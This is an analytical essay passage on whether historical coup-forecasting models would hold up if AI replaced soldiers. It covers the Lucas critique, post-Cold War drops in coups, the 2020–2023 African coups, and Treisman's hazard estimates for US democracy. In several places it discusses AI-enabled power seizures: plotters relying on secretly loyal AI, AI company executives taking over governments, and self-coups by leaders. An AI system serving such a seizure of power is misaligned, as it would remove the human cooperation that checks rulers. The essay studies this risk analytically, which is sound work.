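Later research gave forecasters another reason to keep their models. Vansteenberghe cites a 2003 study in which Estrella and Fuhrer tested models across changes in American monetary policy. Some models that explicitly represented people's expectations, as Lucas had recommended, were less stable than older-style models fitted to past correlations.

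However, the tests may have missed real breaks. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, found that a common test could not detect the problem in small samples. Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, simulated an economy with a known break, a change in central bank policy. In 20,000 simulations, each with 82 quarters of data before the change and 61 after it, the standard Chow test detected the break in the equations for output and inflation no more than 10% of the time. The test assumes that a model's typical error is the same size before and after the break, but the policy change had also shrunk the errors. Correcting for this made detection about five times as likely, though the test still performed poorly for output.

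The economists who found no breaks might therefore have been right about the economy, or their tests might have been too weak to detect breaks. But even strong evidence of stability would only show that a relation survived the changes that happened. Vansteenberghe makes this point about relations estimated under a single set of rules. Almost all coup data come from a world in which armies were made of people, so a relation that was stable in those data might still fail once AI is in use.

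Most of this evidence also concerns fairly limited changes, after which central banks still set interest rates and firms still set prices. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites an argument by Leeper and Zha that old relations can remain a good guide when a policy change is so modest that the public takes a long time to notice it. This is a sensible defence of economic forecasts, and it probably applies to an army that uses AI for paperwork. It does not apply where AI takes over the work of soldiers, because the machines can replace their labour whether or not anyone has noticed. Plotters who relied on secretly loyal AI would benefit from nobody noticing.

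### Could forecasters adapt as they go?

Armies are unlikely to automate overnight, so forecasters could refit their models as AI spreads. Economists already have methods for this. *A Lucas Critique Compliant SVAR model with Observation-driven Time-varying Parameters* (2021), for example, lets the weights change over time without modelling each person's decisions, and argues that this is a legitimate answer to Lucas. Gradual adoption would also let forecasters begin to estimate the weight on concentrated control, because if some countries automated their armies in 2030 and others in 2040, that column would no longer contain only zeros.

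A model adapts faster if it counts older years less, but because coups are rare, this leaves it with little data. If each year counts 10% less than the one after it, the whole record is worth about ten recent years, or 20 to 40 coup attempts at recent rates, which isn't much for estimating changes in a dozen or more of the model's weights. The first countries to automate may also be rich ones, where coups are particularly rare, so many years without a coup would reveal little about the effects of automation on coup risk.

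The effects of automation might not be gradual, either. Davidson guesses that a loyal 10% of an automated force might be enough for a coup, which suggests a threshold. Data from armies that were 2% or 5% automated could show no effect, and a model refitted each year would project that pattern past the threshold. Lucas made a similar point about economics. Some policy changes cause people's behaviour to jump immediately, so he called it "false and misleading" to hope that economic relations would shift slowly enough for forecasts to stay roughly right for a while.

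A better reason to keep the old models is that AI may change who can carry out a coup more than who wants to. Leaders will presumably still want to stay in office, and economic crises will still create grievances. Courts, legislatures and term limits may still restrain leaders or give them a reason to act. LSE's analysis describes coup risk in terms of motive and opportunity, but forecasters can't easily keep the part of a model that measures motive and replace the rest, because the analysis also found that the strongest predictors capture both. A recent coup, for example, could indicate that officers have grievances, that they know how to organize, or both, and the old data don't easily show which.

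How well such a model would work probably depends on who is plotting. If a president used obedient machines to stay in office beyond a term limit, old data on leaders, elections and institutions would still describe the plotter and the constraints on them, though past success rates would probably understate the chance of success. If the head of an AI company tried to take over a government, few of the usual variables would describe the plotter. The ranking of countries by risk might also need to change. The United States ranked low in Ward and Beger's forecast for 2017, but it is home to several of the companies whose executives Forethought worries about.

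## Did coup forecasts hold up through earlier changes in the world?

Since forecasters' data begin, the conditions for staging a coup have changed at least once, when the Cold War ended around 1990. They may have changed again around 2020, when soldiers began taking power in one African country after another. For both episodes, researchers can compare the predictions implied by models fitted to earlier years with what happened next.

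### The end of the Cold War

Coup attempts fell from an average of 12 a year in the 1960s to about 3 a year in the 2010s, according to *Political Fragility* (Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, 2024), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper that uses Powell and Thyne's data. The number of independent countries grew over that period, so the average country's risk fell even further.

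Part of this decline was gradual and part was sudden. *Population Age Structure and the Vulnerability of States to Coups d'État* (Cincotta, 2023) separates the two with a model whose main predictor is a population's median age. Young countries tend to be poor, with weak institutions and many young adults competing for few jobs. As populations grew older, successful coups became rarer. Cincotta also found a one-time drop between 1990 and 1994 that affected young and old countries alike, so he fitted one logistic curve to 1970–1989 and another to 1995–2019.

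His coefficients imply these chances of a successful coup in a single year:

| Median age | 1970–1989 | 1995–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 | 5.3% | 2.4% |
| 23 | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 30 | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| 40 | 1.2% | 0.2% |

Countries with younger populations had a higher risk of coups both during the Cold War and after it, but the level of risk fell a great deal. A country with a median age of 30 had about the same risk during the Cold War as a country with a median age of 17.5 has had since. Forecasters who kept using the Cold War curve after 1995 would have ranked countries in the right order, but they would have expected more than twice as many coups as they would have with the new curve.

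There are several explanations for the sudden drop, and the loss of superpower backing fits its timing better than new rules against coups do. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both supported military governments that took their side, so an officer who seized power could hope for a rich sponsor. That hope faded when the rivalry ended. Since 1986, US law has restricted aid to countries after a coup, although Cincotta notes that critics accuse the State Department of avoiding the law. The Organisation of African Unity, which later became the African Union, adopted a rule against unconstitutional changes of government in 2000. The US law came a few years before the drop and the African rule several years after it, so neither is likely to be the main cause, though both may have helped to keep coups rare.

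Coups also began to end differently. *Putsch for Democracy* (Goemans and Marinov 2008) found that the vast majority of successful coups before 1990 installed their leaders durably in power, whereas most of those between 1991 and 2001 led to competitive elections within five years. The paper attributes this change to outside pressure, which had created an "electoral norm" that coup leaders had to respect. *Electoral Reversals*, a paper on the same question, adds that a weak state ought to help a coup leader hold on to power, so weakness at home cannot easily explain the elections. If officers could no longer expect to keep power, fewer had a reason to seize it, which may also help explain why coups became rarer.

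Outside pressure may not explain all of the elections. Cincotta found that coups in countries with older populations made up a growing share of all coups, and that they were nearly twice as likely as coups in young countries to start with a mass uprising. Protesters who bring down a government often want elections, so this shift could explain some of the elections.

The Monkey Cage's *Coups and Democracy* (2012) used the finding to offer some hope for Mali after its coup that year, since the country depended heavily on Western aid. Mali held elections in 2013, but soldiers took power again in 2020, and in 2025 the military government gave its leader a renewable five-year term without an election. Gabon held an election within two years of its 2023 coup, and the coup leader won. The norm of holding elections after coups may have weakened, or coup leaders may have learned to satisfy it by winning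 elections themselves.

Forecasters' data did not record the loss of a foreign sponsor, so a model fitted before 1990 could not have predicted the later drop in coups.

### A model that became less accurate

A test of a broader kind of forecast gives less reason to think that rankings last. In 2010, Jack Goldstone and colleagues published a model of political instability, which covers civil wars, mass killings and abrupt changes of regime, some of them coups. The model had only four predictors: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against minorities. Partial democracies with bitterly divided factions had the highest risk, with odds of instability more than thirty times those of full autocracies.

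Goldstone and colleagues tested the model as if an analyst had started using it in 1994. For each year from 1995 to 2004, they estimated its weights from earlier years only, then ranked the world's countries using data from two years before. Instability broke out 21 times in those ten years, and 18 of the outbreaks (86%) were in countries the model had ranked in the top fifth for risk. The top fifth also included 233 country-years in which no instability followed, so only about 7% of its country-years were followed by an outbreak.

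Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) reassessed the model over a longer period in *The Future is a Moving Target*. They found that its predictive power varied substantially over time, peaking in 1995–2004, the decade Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test, and was relatively poor in more recent years.

The Arab uprisings of the early 2010s broke out in autocracies, which the model rated as fairly safe, but Bowlsby and colleagues found that the uprisings alone did not account for the decline. They also found similar problems in two other models, one of nonviolent uprisings by Erica Chenoweth and Jay Ulfelder, and one of armed conflict by Håvard Hegre and colleagues. They concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

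The original test may also have overstated the model's accuracy. Goldstone and colleagues re-estimated the weights using only earlier data, but they had chosen the four predictors after studying cases up to 2003. Those cases included 17 of the 21 outbreaks in the test. The other four were a fairer test, and the model ranked three of them in the top fifth, but four cases are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

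The timing of the decline also suggests that forecasters can't rely on obvious turning points to know when to adjust a model. The model performed well just after the Cold War ended, although most of its data came from the Cold War. It performed worse later, and no single event marked the point at which forecasters should have stopped trusting it.

### The coups of 2020 to 2023

In August 2020, soldiers overthrew the president of Mali. The military took power in Chad, Guinea, Sudan and again in Mali in 2021, and twice in Burkina Faso in 2022. Officers seized power in Niger in July 2023 and in Gabon a month later. Many people call these the Sahel coups, after the region south of the Sahara, though Guinea and Gabon lie mostly or entirely outside it. Outside Africa, the army took power in Myanmar in February 2021. *The 2021 Coup Pandemic*, by Zulueta-Fülscher and Noël, reports that 2021 had more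 successful coups than any year in the previous two decades. They took place in authoritarian regimes such as Chad and in Myanmar, a weak democracy.

It is less clear that the underlying rate of coups had changed. Cebotari and colleagues count 15 attempts between the start of 2020 and early September 2023. At their 2010s rate of about three a year, we would expect 11 in that time, and chance alone would produce 15 or more about one time in seven. The Hindu's count for the 2010s was nearer two a year, which would lower that chance to about one in fifty. Neither calculation accounts for clustering, which makes a run of coups more likely even if the average rate stays the same. Cebotari and colleagues found that 65% of coups since 1950 came within five years of another coup in a neighbouring country.

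Cincotta's figures also suggest that the total was not unusual. His post-Cold War model gives a range of 6 to 11 successful coups worldwide for 2020–2024. Seven had occurred by the end of 2022, and coups in Niger and Gabon then brought the count to nine. The model used no data on coups after 2019, but Cincotta published the forecast in November 2023, after all nine had occurred.

#### How good was the IMF's model?

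Cebotari and colleagues claim that their random forest model gave most of the coups of 2020–2023 a high probability. They trained it on 55 predictors for 192 countries from 1970 to 2019, then used each year's data to forecast coups in the following year, for 2020 to 2022. The AUC was 0.878. Of the ten countries that had coups or attempts, all but Myanmar were among the 25 with the highest forecasts. Choosing 25 countries at random would have caught one or two.

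In this claim, "high" means high compared with other countries. The chart of the 25 highest forecasts stops at 20% a year, so even a country near the top of the list would probably have no coup in a given year. Sixteen of the 25 had no coup, which doesn't necessarily mean their forecasts were wrong. But the paper leaves out these countries' names and probabilities because of political sensitivities, so outsiders cannot check whether the forecasts were calibrated.

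Another weakness of the list of 25 is that it ranks countries by their average forecast over all three years. A recent coup is one of the model's strongest predictors, so Mali's coup in August 2020 raised its forecasts for 2021 and 2022, which helped put Mali on the list that supposedly predicted that coup. The AUC should be less affected by this if it compares each forecast with what happened in the year it was made for.

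Cebotari and colleagues chart the average forecast alongside the number of coups, and the two rise together after 2020. The chart uses separate scales for forecasts and coups, so it doesn't show whether the model predicted the right number. Their evidence is therefore much stronger for the ranking than for the total. They also acknowledge that the model mostly identified lasting differences between countries, such as poverty and weak governance, rather than the shocks that came just before the coups.

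#### CoupCast and other forecasters

CoupCast forecast coups in real time. Curtis Bell created it at One Earth Future, and Clayton Besaw and Matthew Frank later ran it. According to *Predicting Regime Change*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, the team combined a random forest with a set of regression models. They trained the regressions on 1950–1974 to predict coups in 1975, then retrained them a year at a time up to the present. This method tests a model through each change in the world using only the data a forecaster would have had at the time. The dataset included only about 600 coups and attempts.

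According to the article, CoupCast predicted upheavals in Chad and Mali in 2021. The article gives no figures for missed coups or false alarms, so these two successes are weak evidence of CoupCast's accuracy. Mali was also an easy case, since it had had a coup the year before.

Even a complete record would leave some cases in dispute. In May 2022, Mali's military government announced that it had stopped a coup attempt backed by an unnamed Western country. *Reflecting on Coup Risk in Mali*, published by IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, notes that CoupCast had shown a significant risk that month, but also that observers doubted the government's story because the allegations were vague and nobody had seen troops moving. The forecast was another success for CoupCast if the attempt was real, and a false alarm if the government invented it.

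One Earth Future's executive director came to doubt that the forecasts could influence policy, and the foundation handed the project to the University of Central Florida in December 2021. Jonathan Powell, who co-created the Powell and Thyne dataset, now directs the project.

The student researchers at LSE had mixed results with a model covering 1980 to 2024. The model rated Burkina Faso as high risk in 2022 because nine of the ten most similar past cases had gone on to have coups. It missed the attack on the US Capitol in 2021 and the storming of Brazil's government buildings in 2023. The researchers say it missed both because it measures conditions such as military influence and cannot detect the effects of political rhetoric or the erosion of electoral norms. This limit also matters for forecasting AI-enabled seizures of power, since some of the risk that Forethought describes comes from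 elected leaders who gradually remove the checks on their power.

LSE's researchers describe their 2024 forecast for Haiti, about 30%, as relatively low, and report that a coup followed within weeks. In Ward and Beger's forecast for 2017, the highest figure for any country was 12%. If 30% is low, LSE's numbers probably don't work as annual probabilities, though they may still be useful for ranking countries. LSE's researchers prefer to measure how far a country's risk has risen above its own average, and Haiti's was 1.57 standard deviations above. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about nine of the 150 countries would exceed that level every year, so this measure would also produce many false alarms.

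### After the wave

After Gabon's coup, no coup succeeded in Africa for more than two years. Soldiers then took power in Madagascar in October 2025 and in Guinea-Bissau the following month, and an attempt in Benin failed in December. The latest entry on Powell and Thyne's list of coup attempts is a provisional one for Niger in August 2026.

The lull shows how much a forecast of the total depends on which years it is based on. In August 2024, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked a crowd of forecasters whether a coup would succeed in Africa in the next six months (*Will there be a successful coup d’état in Africa*, 2024). Nine had succeeded there in the three years to August 2023. If that rate had continued, the chance of at least one in any six months would have been about 78%. The 2010s suggest a chance of about one in three, assuming that half of that decade's 22 attempts succeeded and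 70% were in Africa, in line with broader averages. The lower figure did better until October 2025, but either period would have been a reasonable choice at the time.

The IMF's model ranked Niger as high-risk before the country's 2023 coup, so another attempt there is no surprise. It is harder to establish whether the model also ranked Madagascar and Benin highly. If they were among the sixteen unnamed countries on the list, those forecasts look better now than they did in 2023.

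### Do rankings last longer than totals?

Forecasters could reasonably conclude that a change in the world makes the predicted number of coups unreliable but leaves the ranking of countries mostly intact. Cincotta's two curves support this most directly, because he fitted one only to data from before the change and the other only to data from after it. But his model is so simple that it can only rank countries from youngest to oldest or the reverse. It shows that the general direction of the ranking stayed the same, but not whether the order held among countries of a similar age, where forecasters most need help.

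Ward and Beger provide weaker support. Their model ranked countries well in its test years, and they expected its totals to be too high. But their training data ran to 2006 and the IMF's to 2019, so both sets included many years after the Cold War. Neither study tested a model trained only on data from before the Cold War ended.

A high AUC can also come from easy comparisons. Most countries never have a high risk of a coup, and much of a model's score comes from ranking them below a few dozen poor and unstable ones. A list of poor countries with recent coups might score nearly as well. The IMF paper doesn't compare its model with such a list or with Ward and Beger's forecasts.

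The instability model is the main evidence against the idea that rankings of coup risk hold up over time. Goldstone and colleagues had tested it as a ranking, and Bowlsby and colleagues found that it lost predictive power in later years. Most of that power came from political institutions, which may be less stable predictors than poverty or age. The model predicted civil wars as well as changes of regime, so its decline doesn't prove that a ranking of coup risk would decline too.

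The link between young populations and coups has lasted longer than any particular list of high-risk countries. Bolivia and Argentina have had the most coups since 1950, with 23 and 20, and a 1970 ranking that simply counted past coups would have kept them near the top. But Latin America and the Caribbean have had 24% of all coups since 1950 and only 8% of those since 2000, while sub-Saharan Africa has had 46% of coups since 1950 and 71% of those since 2000. A ranking by population age would have tracked this shift better, because Latin American populations grew older.

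Rankings have therefore tended to outlast totals, but mainly because they rely on large differences between countries that change slowly.

### Why automation is a harder test

After the Cold War, an officer plotting a coup was less likely to find a foreign sponsor and more likely to lose aid or face demands for an election, but he still needed soldiers to take the capital. Plotters still needed soldiers after 2020. State armed forces carried out all the 2021 coups that Zulueta-Fülscher and Noël studied, and Cebotari and colleagues mention reports that Niger's coup began when the president tried to dismiss the head of his own guard. A ranking's accuracy through these changes is therefore only weak evidence that it would stay accurate if automation reduced the need for soldiers.

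The Cold War's end also lowered the risk in young and old countries alike, and a change that moves every country's risk in the same direction is unlikely to alter their ranking much. AI, however, could affect countries very unequally. The first armies to automate may belong to rich countries with older populations, which are near the bottom of the present ranking. On Cincotta's post-Cold War curve, a country with a median age of 17.5 has about twelve times the risk of one with a median age of 40. To reverse their order, AI would have to multiply the older country's risk by more than twelve while leaving the younger one's unchanged. The Cold War's end changed the risk by a smaller factor, between two and six at the ages in the table, but removing the need for soldiers would be a more fundamental change than removing a sponsor.

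Forecasters recovered from the drop in the 1990s because ordinary coups kept happening, and by 2019 Cincotta could fit a new curve to 25 years of them. There may never be a comparable set of AI-enabled coups.

The failures are more informative about AI than the successes. The instability model became less accurate while armies, rebels and protest movements still consisted of people. If ordinary political change was enough to cause that decline, forecasters have little reason to expect a coup model to stay accurate through a much larger change, in which AI systems replace people in fighting.

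## How low is the historical risk in established democracies?

Rich countries with older populations may be the first to automate their armies, and coup forecasters have the fewest cases to learn from in those countries. Most of them are established democracies, meaning they have been democratic for decades. Political scientists often call such democracies consolidated, and by most definitions, soldiers have never overthrown the government of a consolidated democracy. Daniel Treisman, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, has made the most detailed attempt to quantify the risk.

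### Wealth and age

*Democracy and Development* (Przeworski et al., 2000) reported that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, when its income per person was about $6,000 in 1985 dollars. Milan Svolik found in 2015 that a democracy's odds of survival rise sharply after about 20 years. *Is democracy in danger?* (Treisman, 2021) found support for both ideas in Polity, a dataset that rates countries from −10 to +10 and counts those with 6 or more as democracies. In 73% of the breakdowns in Polity, the country had been democratic for less than 20 years and had an income below $10,000 a person.

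The highest income at which a democracy has failed is a record that later cases have broken. Argentina's income in 1975 was roughly $13,000 in the 2011 dollars that Treisman uses. In a 2018 essay for Good Authority, he wrote that no democracy had failed with an income above $22,000 or after surviving for 65 years. By 2021 he had raised the income record to $26,000 because Hungary, which the earlier limit would have classed as safe, had fallen below the thresholds of two datasets in 2018. His age record fell to 52 years, probably because he had replaced one of his datasets. The United States was far beyond both records, with an income of $55,000 in 2018 and, by Polity's count, 218 years of democracy.

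### A hazard for each country

Treisman also fitted survival models, which estimate the hazard of breakdown for each democracy in each year. He used a type called a Weibull model:

hazard = p × t^(p−1) × e^(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here t is the time since the democracy began, and p determines whether the hazard rises or falls as the democracy ages. Each weight b sets the proportion by which its predictor x raises or lowers the hazard. The predictors were income, economic growth, earlier years of democracy, earlier breakdowns, whether the country had a presidential system, its latest democracy score, how democratic its neighbours were, whether the Cold War had ended, and whether democracies had recently grown faster than other countries.

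He fitted the model separately for five thresholds. One was Polity's, and another was the "free" rating from Freedom House, an American organization that scores political rights and civil liberties. Two came from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a Gothenburg-based project that combines the ratings of thousands of experts. The last came from the Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy, which records whether countries hold competitive elections in which virtually all adults can vote.

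In the Polity version, which covers 3,656 country-years, doubling a country's income cuts its hazard by about a third. Each extra percentage point of growth cuts it by 8%, and each earlier breakdown multiplies it by more than four. Higher income and faster growth also lower the hazard in most other versions. Inequality, which many theories treat as a cause of democratic failure, has no reliable effect.

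Treisman then tested the V-Dem versions on years not used to fit them. Using data up to 2018, he listed the 20 electoral democracies and the 20 liberal democracies with the highest hazards. Electoral democracies hold free and fair elections, and liberal democracies also have strong checks on the executive. The lists included four of the seven electoral democracies that lost that status in 2019–2020 and all four liberal democracies that lost theirs. Morgan and colleagues had identified three of the seven and three of the four, using machine learning and about 450 predictors. But there were only about 40 liberal democracies at the time, so even 20 drawn at random would have included all four about one time in twenty.

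A test of totals is more informative, because earlier coup forecasts tended to get totals wrong. Treisman fitted simpler models, using only income and the strength of the state's administration, to data up to 1999, then added up the hazards they implied for 2000–2018. The predicted number of breakdowns was close to the actual number for the Polity threshold (22 predicted, 22 actual), Freedom House (24 and 22) and the Lexical Index (30 and 31), but V-Dem recorded 40 breakdowns against a prediction of 19. Treisman used each later year's actual income, so a real forecaster would have done somewhat worse.

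### One in three thousand

Using the Polity threshold, Treisman estimated in his Good Authority essay that the United States had less than a 1 in 3,000 chance of democratic breakdown in 2016. The hazard was 78 times higher for Germany in 1932, the year before Adolf Hitler became chancellor, and 203 times higher for Chile in 1972, the year before General Augusto Pinochet's coup.

In his 2021 paper, Treisman estimates that the United States had a hazard of about 1 in 2,500 in 2018. The hazards for Germany and Chile before their democracies failed were 115 and 234 times higher. When he dropped the predictors that had no significant effect, the ratios fell to 62 and 154. He cautions that the numbers are rough, but every version puts the United States well below any democracy that has failed. The closest is Greece in 1949, whose hazard was nearly five times higher. The American economy would have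 to shrink by about 62% in a year to bring the hazard up to Chile's.

The ratios can make the model sound better at spotting danger than it is. Its hazard was only 11% for Chile in 1972 and about 5% for Germany in 1932, so someone using it would have expected both democracies to survive another year. A low hazard is therefore reassuring only if it is very low, as the American one is, and the tests can't check hazards that low. Most of the failures the models predicted correctly happened in poorer and younger democracies, and a hazard of 1 in 2,500 would produce too few failures in a few decades for anyone to tell whether it should have been 1 in 250.

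The estimate also depends on the threshold. For the latest year in each dataset, Treisman put the American hazard at about 1 in 170 for losing Freedom House's "free" rating, 1 in 1,400 for ceasing to be a democracy on V-Dem's measure, and 1 in 5 million for ceasing to be one on the Lexical Index. All three are low, but the highest is about 30,000 times the lowest.

### Who ends democracies

The Lexical Index classifies each breakdown of democracy by how it happened, and Treisman compiled similar classifications for the Polity and Freedom House data. He counted a breakdown as a coup if the armed or security forces helped remove an elected government by using or threatening violence, and as an incumbent transformation if an elected leader undermined democracy from within, usually by abolishing or manipulating elections.

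| Dataset | Coup | Incumbent | War or invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polity (from the early 1800s) | 44% | 49% | 8% |
| Lexical Index (from the early 1800s) | 51% | 39% | 10% |
| Freedom House (from 1972) | 23% | 76% | 1% |

Freedom House's figures differ from the others partly because its ratings start in 1972 and so leave out the many coups of the 1950s and 1960s. Its standard is also stricter, so a country can lose its "free" rating through a decline that would not take it below Polity's threshold.

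Coups have since become a less common way for democracies to end. On the Lexical Index, they account for about half of all recorded breakdowns but only about a third of those between 2000 and 2018. Treisman attributes the change to a sharp fall in coups rather than an unusual number of power grabs by incumbents. He models the two kinds of breakdown separately, and in all three datasets the hazard of a coup after 1989 is less than half of what it was before, other things being equal. The hazard of a power grab by an incumbent is 1.6 to 2.8 times higher, but none of these differences is statistically significant.

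None of the richest or oldest democracies to fail in Treisman's data fell to a military coup. Across his five thresholds, the richest were Malaysia in 2014, Poland in 2016, Turkey in 2018 and Hungary in 2018, which was the richest under two of them. The oldest, leaving out Freedom House because its ratings start so late, were Greece in 1915, Venezuela in 2008, India in 2019 and Portugal in 2020. Some of these codings are debatable, especially Portugal's, but they suggest that wealth and age have protected democracies better against military officers than against elected leaders.

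### The United States loses a status

V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman et al., 2026) reported that the United States was no longer a liberal democracy, for the first time in over 50 years. Its score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025. Only six countries have had a larger one-year drop since 2000, five after military coups and the sixth, Tunisia, after a self-coup. V-Dem's founder, Staffan Lindberg, said that Viktor Orbán took about four years to suppress Hungary's democratic institutions as far as President Trump had suppressed America's in one (Verfassungsblog, *Losing Liberal Democracy*, 2026).

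This does not refute the claim that the risk was tiny, because the 1 in 3,000 was the probability of falling below Polity's threshold for democracy, whereas the United States fell below V-Dem's much higher threshold for *liberal* democracy. That threshold requires effective checks on the executive by the legislature and courts, as well as protection of civil liberties. V-Dem still classifies the United States as an electoral democracy, and its ratings of American elections were stable. Given the uncertainty in the ratings, Nord and colleagues mark the country as one that might belong in the higher category, as they do Canada and the United Kingdom.

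| Threshold | Treisman's annual hazard for the US | Status for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Polity: democracy | 1 in 2,500 | Below |
| V-Dem: democracy | 1 in 1,400 | Above |
| Freedom House: "free" | 1 in 170 | Above |
| V-Dem: liberal democracy | Charted as low | Below |

The last row does count against Treisman. He charted the hazard of the United States losing its status as a liberal democracy and concluded that all his indicators showed an extremely low hazard in recent years. But the model behind that chart used only 1,592 country-years, with so few failures that he couldn't get the model to work when he added inequality.

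A much simpler method would have given a higher risk. V-Dem counted 45 liberal democracies in 2009 and 31 in 2025, a net loss of about 2% a year. At that rate, a typical liberal democracy had roughly a one in seven chance of losing the status between 2019 and 2025. The American downgrade was unusual for such an old and rich democracy, but countries often lose the status, and some regain it. Chile and Czechia were among the four that lost it in 2019–2020, and V-Dem counted both as liberal democracies in 2025.

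The first row looks worse for him because the 1 in 3,000 figure is based on Polity. The Center for Systemic Peace, which maintains the index, scored the United States at +5 at the end of 2020, just below its threshold for democracy, then at +8 for 2021. It has scored the country at 0 since 20 January 2025, and its separate list of coups includes a successful "presidential coup" on that day. In *The US Is No Longer a Democracy. Will It Stay That Way?*, Victor explains that the label refers to Trump's second inauguration after his criminal indictments and convictions, together with a July 2024 Supreme Court ruling that gave presidents sweeping immunity.

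If the annual hazard was 1 in 2,500, the chance of any breakdown in the seven years from 2019 to 2025 was about 1 in 360. Either the model or the centre's coders must have been badly wrong about the United States. Treisman blames the coders for the 2020 score. They rated the limits on Trump's power as weaker than those on Robert Mugabe's in Zimbabwe, yet they had given the United States a perfect score for such limits during the anti-communist purges of the 1950s. He argues that the checks worked after the 2020 election, because courts and state officials rejected Trump's attempts to overturn the result.

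His case against the 2020 score is persuasive, and the 2025 score is also hard to defend in full. The centre rated the American president as having "unlimited executive authority", although the Supreme Court has since ruled against his tariffs, and no leader was illegally removed on inauguration day. The indices agree more on the direction of change. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy* compares V-Dem, Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit, all of which lowered the country's score for 2025. Freedom House lowered it only slightly, from 84 to 81 out of 100, and still rated the country "free". Pew left Polity out of its charts because the project has lacked consistent funding and no longer publishes annual updates.

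### The dispute over expert ratings

A country's score may fall because the experts rating it have become harsher rather than because its government has become worse. Andrew Little and Anne Meng raised this concern in a 2023 article that compared expert ratings with objective indicators, such as how often incumbents lose elections. These indicators showed much less backsliding around the world than the ratings did. Treisman (2024) agreed in a reply, *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*, and suggested why people might overestimate the danger.

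Other scholars have contested the criticism, and part of the disagreement is about how to average across countries. When countries are weighted by population, the objective indicators fell somewhat over the decade. *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety* attributes that fall entirely to China and India, and favors weighting countries equally when the question is how countries are changing. Nord and colleagues prefer population weights because democracy is rule by the people, and they don't think progress in small countries makes up for decline in large ones. Neither average helps much in forecasting the risk in a single rich democracy.

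Objective indicators would also have missed most of what V-Dem reported about the United States. V-Dem's experts found that Congress had become a far weaker check on the president, not that elections had become unfair, and counting how often incumbents lose doesn't measure the strength of Congress. The downgrade could therefore be correct even if Little and Meng are right about the world as a whole.

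Treisman rejected V-Dem's measure of political polarization as a predictor partly because it rated the United States in 2020 as more polarized than Germany in 1932 or Rwanda in 1994. But his hazard estimates also depend on expert-coded datasets, so anyone who dismisses the recent American downgrades because experts are unreliable has the same reason to doubt the 1 in 3,000 estimate. To dismiss the downgrades and still rely on that estimate, one would have to show that the coders changed their standards, as Treisman tried to do for Polity.

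In the final version of *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?*, Treisman (2023) still judged a democratic breakdown in the United States extremely unlikely. But experts surveyed for Protect Democracy's *Authoritarian Threat Index* put the chance at 19.2% over four years. This is about 5% a year, roughly what Treisman's model estimated for Germany in 1932.

### The nearest cases

A forecaster may or may not find any coups in established democracies, depending on which countries and events they include. Five cases from the second half of the twentieth century come close to qualifying.

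In May 1958, French officers and settlers in Algeria rebelled, and paratroopers took control of Corsica. When a landing near Paris seemed imminent, parliament voted Charles de Gaulle into power, and he replaced the constitution. Three years later, four retired generals who opposed his plans for Algeria seized Algiers. De Gaulle broadcast an appeal to the troops, many conscripts refused to follow the generals, and the revolt collapsed within days.

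Greek colonels took power in 1967 with tanks in the streets of Athens and ruled for seven years. The Chilean armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende in 1973. In February 1981, a lieutenant colonel of Spain's Civil Guard stormed parliament with about 200 men and held its members overnight. The king ordered the army to stay loyal, and most commanders did.

| Case | Coup attempt by Powell and Thyne's definition? | Did democracy break down? | Established democracy? |
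|---|---|---|---|
| France 1958 | Arguable | Yes for Polity, excluded by Treisman | Depends on how one treats the German occupation |
| France 1961 | Yes, failed | No | Depends on how one treats the German occupation |
| Greece 1967 | Yes, succeeded | Yes, but the Lexical Index dates it to 1965 | No |
| Chile 1973 | Yes, succeeded | Yes | Old but not rich |
| Spain 1981 | Yes, failed | No | No |

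France in 1958 is the hardest case to classify. The officers' revolt was illegal and overt, but parliament's vote was legal. Treisman left the case out because de Gaulle's rise fitted none of his categories. French democracy was then about 14 years old if its age is counted from the end of the German occupation, and over 80 if the occupation is ignored. Treisman excludes foreign occupations when he reports the ages at which democracies failed. A forecaster who followed that logic and counted failed attempts would have to record at least one coup attempt in an old democracy, in 1961.

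Chile had held regular elections for four decades by 1973, so it would pass a test based on age alone. But illiterate adults could not vote until 1970, so Chilean democracy would be only three years old under a definition that requires universal suffrage. Spain fails any test of age, since its first free elections after Francisco Franco's dictatorship were in 1977.

No democracy that is both old and rich has had a successful military coup. Including failed attempts adds France, and dropping the wealth requirement adds Chile. If attempts by incumbents also count, the South Korean president's declaration of martial law in 2024 has to be considered. Among all democracies, of which there were roughly 90, Polity's measure shows 22 breakdowns between 2000 and 2018 and V-Dem's shows 40, an annual rate of between 1% and 2.5%. Broader classes therefore provide more events, but a smaller share of their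 countries resemble the United States.

### What kept the rate low

The record is strong evidence that a traditional military coup is very unlikely in a rich, old democracy, as long as armies consist of people. It covers decades in many countries, several of which went through serious crises. The failures in France and Spain also show that such coups fail when too few other soldiers join the plotters.

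The evidence that the risk is low is weaker for incumbents. They have ended richer and older democracies than soldiers have, and the thresholds that seemed to protect such countries have shifted within a few years. Treisman may still be right that a rich democracy seldom becomes an autocracy. But the American case shows that limits on a leader can weaken quickly even where the estimated hazard is extremely low, and an AI-enabled self-coup might start in such a country after those limits have weakened.

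The low rate may be almost irrelevant to a seizure of power that needs few people. Treisman cites a common explanation of why development protects democracy, which is that educated and well-connected citizens are better able to monitor their leaders and resist a power grab. Their resistance works largely because a government needs people's cooperation, and Forethought is concerned that AI could remove that need.

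The loyalty of officers could lose its value in the same way. Treisman re-examined a study of 20 Latin American countries that had linked the attitudes of political elites to democratic breakdown. He found that the link depended on Argentina and Uruguay, where the armed forces had favoured dictatorship before all five breakdowns, four of which were coups. He was reassured that military leaders in Western democracies appear committed to democracy, but wrote that there would be reason to worry if that changed.

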